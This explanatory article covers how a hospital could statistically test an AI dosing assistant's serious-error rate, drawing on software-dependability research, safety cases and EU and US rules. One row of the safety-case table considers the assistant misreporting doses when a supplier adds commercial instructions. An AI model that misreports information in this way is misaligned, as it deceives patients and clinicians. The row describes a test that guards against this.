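Suppose a supplier claims that at most one in 1,000 of its assistant's answers contains a serious error, and pharmacists check 100 randomly chosen answers. If they confirm three serious errors, the claim is almost certainly false, because an assistant that met it would make three or more serious errors in fewer than one in 6,000 such tests.

If the pharmacists find no errors, they learn much less. An assistant that only just met the claim would pass this test 90% of the time, but one that was wrong ten times as often would still pass 37% of the time.

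This reasoning works only if the errors come from a random sample of the requests that the claim covers. A tester who searches a million answers and finds three serious errors has refuted a claim that the assistant never makes them, and may have found a fault worth fixing. But the tester hasn't refuted a claim that it makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 answers, because three in a million is far below that rate.

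### The rule of three

If the assistant's true rate of serious errors is p and its errors are independent, the chance that n answers contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three, under which the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. If 3,000 answers contain no errors, the bound is about one error in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that.

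A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n. One error in 3,000 answers supports a bound of only about 1 in 630, and the hospital would need about 4,700 answers with only one error to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. It should also choose the test size in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the bound too optimistic.

The table shows how the work grows if a pharmacist takes five minutes to check each answer.

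| Highest error rate to rule out | Clean answers needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The assistant could generate three million answers fairly quickly, but checking them would take one pharmacist about 140 working years. A second model could mark them instead, but its mistakes would weaken the evidence. If it marks a random fifth of the wrong answers as correct, 3,000 answers with no errors found support an upper limit on the error rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it misses every error that comes from an outdated drug list, no number of answers marked correct can put a limit on the rate of those errors.

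### One failure per billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour. If the rate is constant, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/t after t hours without a failure. Supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single copy. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

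*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as the most frequently quoted requirement for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, though the official figure excluded software faults. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

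The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

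Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each one takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing total testing nearly 12-fold increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold.

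Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a program should believe after it runs for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000.

Testing a dosing assistant could take less time than testing flight software, because the assistant receives requests slowly and testers can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 1.3 years. But testers must also decide whether each output is right, which is the slow part for the hospital. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree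 that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main limit then becomes how far the test equipment and the method for judging outputs can be trusted.

They also reject the common reading that their argument set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. A hospital can realistically test a claim of one serious error in 1,000 uses, so their argument does not make testing the dosing assistant futile.

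### Prior evidence and redundancy

Engineers can combine test results with other evidence, such as a supplier's record with similar products, but this helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, assuming no prior knowledge of the success rate, the chance of another success after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system misses its target. The National Academies also warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

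Expert judgment can support stronger claims, but any remaining doubt limits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) formalize such doubt in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, since we can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the dosing assistant makes at most one serious error in 10,000 answers. If the expert is mistaken, the assistant might make a serious error every time. The worst-case chance of a serious error in the next answer is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the maximum rate the expert believes likely.

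Testing and prior evidence work well together here, because an assistant that was usually wrong could not give 3,000 answers without an error. After such a test, the worst-case chance of an error in the next answer falls to about 1 in 9,900, while the rule of three alone would support only 1 in 1,000. The improvement depends entirely on the expert's 99%, so the hospital would need a good reason to believe that figure.

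Another reply is to use several systems and take a vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million executions. If failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a system failure in one hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

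Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently by running 27 of them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. Language models from different companies also share many wrong answers, so there is no reason to expect their failures to be independent.

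Testing can refute the claim that two versions fail independently, but it can't establish it when failures are very rare. If the two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, avoid having to measure this dependence. They extend an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that pairs a complex, highly reliable channel with one that may be perfect, typically because it is very simple. A perfect channel never fails, so both can fail only if the simple one is imperfect:

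P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

Suppose the assistant recommends more than the maximum permitted dose once in 1,000 answers, and a short program blocks any dose above the maximum in a fixed table. If engineers have good grounds to be 99% sure that the program and its table contain no faults, the chance that such a dose gets through is at most 1 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out that any engineer can do this arithmetic. This limit applies only to doses above the maximum, not to smaller ones that are wrong for a particular patient.

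### Restricted use and precursors

Designers can also set up the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. A hospital could similarly limit the assistant to stocked drugs and adult patients, and require a pharmacist's approval for the most dangerous drugs.

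When the final harm is too rare to observe, the hospital can estimate it from more common events that lead to it. Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in one answer in 1,000, nurses miss one serious error in five, and the ordering software passes one in 50 of those. Then

1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 1/250,000

Ruling out a higher rate directly would take 750,000 clean requests. Estimating the three parts takes a few thousand checked answers and a few hundred planted errors.

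Multiplying these rates gives a misleading result if they depend on each other. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that they are independent. If a quarter of the assistant's serious errors come from an outdated drug list that the ordering software also uses, the software will miss all of those errors. The harm rate is then about 1 in 19,000, 13 times the original estimate. The hospital should therefore test the software on the assistant's real errors, especially those that nurses missed.

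Testers can also concentrate on difficult conditions. Suppose one request in 2,000 concerns a newborn with kidney failure. A random test of 3,000 requests would contain only one or two. If the hospital instead collects 600 such cases and the assistant makes a serious error on 30, its error rate on these cases is 5%. They therefore add one serious error per 40,000 requests overall. If testers don't know how common a condition is, a test on difficult cases can reveal a weakness but can't give an overall error rate.

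Estimates from precursors also miss failures that nobody has thought of and that have no visible warning signs, so they can complement a random sample of ordinary requests but cannot replace it.

### When 3,000 answers count as 300

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 test questions consist of ten differently worded questions about each of 300 drugs. If the assistant has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it will probably get most of that drug's questions wrong. In the extreme case where all ten answers are right or wrong together, the test contains only 300 independent results, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

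For partial dependence, a common approximation is

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per drug and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same drug. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 3,000 answers are worth about 545, and the bound is about 1 in 180. A test with no errors gives no information about ρ, so the hospital has to estimate it from earlier errors or assume the worst. Asking each question about a different drug and patient is safer than adding wordings.

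Clustering also affects records from actual use. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode. For one company, Pony AI, the variance in monthly counts was about three times what independent events would produce, so the uncertainty in its trend was about 1.7 times the standard figure.

Updates also reduce the count. Suppose the assistant has given 3,000 clean answers, but the supplier changed the model five times during the test, and each of the six versions answered 500. The current version's record alone supports an error rate limit no lower than 6 in 1,000. The older answers are still some evidence if the changes were small, but the hospital has to argue that case separately.

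The same caution applies after a repair. If pharmacists find one serious error and the supplier fixes it, the hospital can't count that answer as correct and claim the test found no errors. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. Rerunning the old questions shows whether the repair damaged those answers, but the hospital needs new questions to measure how well the repaired assistant handles cases its supplier hasn't seen.

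### A safety case for the dosing assistant

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It states the claim, the evidence, the assumptions that connect them, and the findings that would defeat the argument. Pan and colleagues describe a similar document, a reliability case, which also lists the changes that make its evidence expire.

The hospital might claim that over the next year, when its nurses ask the assistant about doses of stocked drugs for adult inpatients, at most one answer in 1,000 will contain an error that could seriously harm the patient. The table lists possible evidence for this claim and for the checks around the assistant.

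| Evidence | What it supports | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists found no serious error in 3,000 random adult requests | At most 1 serious error in 1,000 answers | Errors are independent, the drug list is right, and next year's requests are similar | A second review finds an error that the pharmacists missed |
| Nurses missed 40 of 200 planted errors | Nurses miss at most about 25% of serious errors | Real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones | Nurses check less as they come to trust the assistant |
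| Stated confidence matched accuracy in a separate adult test | Low confidence is a sensible reason to call a pharmacist | The match holds within each patient group | The assistant is overconfident about patients with kidney disease |
| The assistant misreported no doses in 300 tests with commercial instructions | At most 1% misreporting under such instructions | The test instructions resemble any that a supplier might add | A new instruction makes it misreport a dose |

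The error gap directly supports the main claim, and the confidence gap supports a rule for referring doubtful answers. The honesty test matters only if someone could give the assistant a reason to misreport.

If the first two limits hold, at most one request in 4,000 leads a nurse to accept a seriously harmful dose (1/1,000 × 1/4). At 50,000 requests a year, that is as many as 12 such doses. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

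The true number may be much lower, but the hospital might reasonably reject a system if the evidence allows for 12 errors a year. To lower that limit to one a year by testing alone, the hospital would need 37,500 error-free answers. An independent check on the dose would probably be cheaper, though the hospital would have to test that check too.

The hospital should also decide before release how many errors would be enough to reject the claim. If the assistant makes serious errors at exactly the limit of 1 in 1,000, pharmacists who check 500 random answers have a 39% chance of finding at least one, but only a 1.4% chance of finding three or more. A single error is therefore a reason to look for the cause, but three or more are a reason to suspend the assistant, or at least to withdraw the claim.

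A score on a broad pharmacology test can establish or refute this claim only if the hospital can separate out the results for adult patients and the drugs it stocks, and can tell which errors are serious.

A nurse also can't tell from the case whether to trust an answer that the detector hasn't flagged. That requires a separate claim about unflagged answers. To show that at most one in 1,000 of them contains a serious error, pharmacists would have to check 3,000 and find no serious errors.

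### Legal requirements and standards

No law or standard discussed here sets an error rate that would settle the hospital's decision. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must declare the level of accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. The article gives no minimum figure and doesn't mention calibration. The Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

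These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, which include medical devices. If the dosing assistant is high-risk because it is a medical device, the later date would apply.

If a supplier puts an assistant on the market before the rules take effect, they will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hospital could therefore use an older assistant for years without the declaration that Article 15 requires, unless its contract with the supplier calls for one.

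Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the standards that would give suppliers a presumption of compliance has been published, and it covers quality management. Until the others are published, two suppliers could each declare 98% accuracy after very different tests. Even if the test is fair, 98% accuracy means 20 wrong answers in 1,000, and the figure doesn't show how many of them are dangerous.

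American guidance deals more directly with updates. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and the tests each change must pass. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan commits the manufacturer to collecting new evidence, though it doesn't make the old version's error-free answers count as evidence for the new version.

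The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published a draft testing method called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Pan and colleagues describe its four stages as stating objectives, building evaluations for the context, applying the measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence. The last stage could help a hospital find the assumptions that a safety case needs to state.

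Functional safety standards have dealt with the same problem for longer. IEC 61508 is an international standard for systems with programmable electronics. Ladkin (2011) writes in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that it generally excludes avionics and medical equipment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that the standard's users still disagreed about what level of reliability they could claim from following its recommended practices.

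Civil aviation's software guidelines specify good development practice but set no numerical error rate, because their drafters concluded that no existing method could estimate one reliably enough. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the guidelines for replacing a demonstration that nobody could give with an insufficient one. Others have since cited their argument to defend the guidelines, saying that nobody should demand an impossible proof. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices still requires some estimate of how often systems that pass each one later fail.
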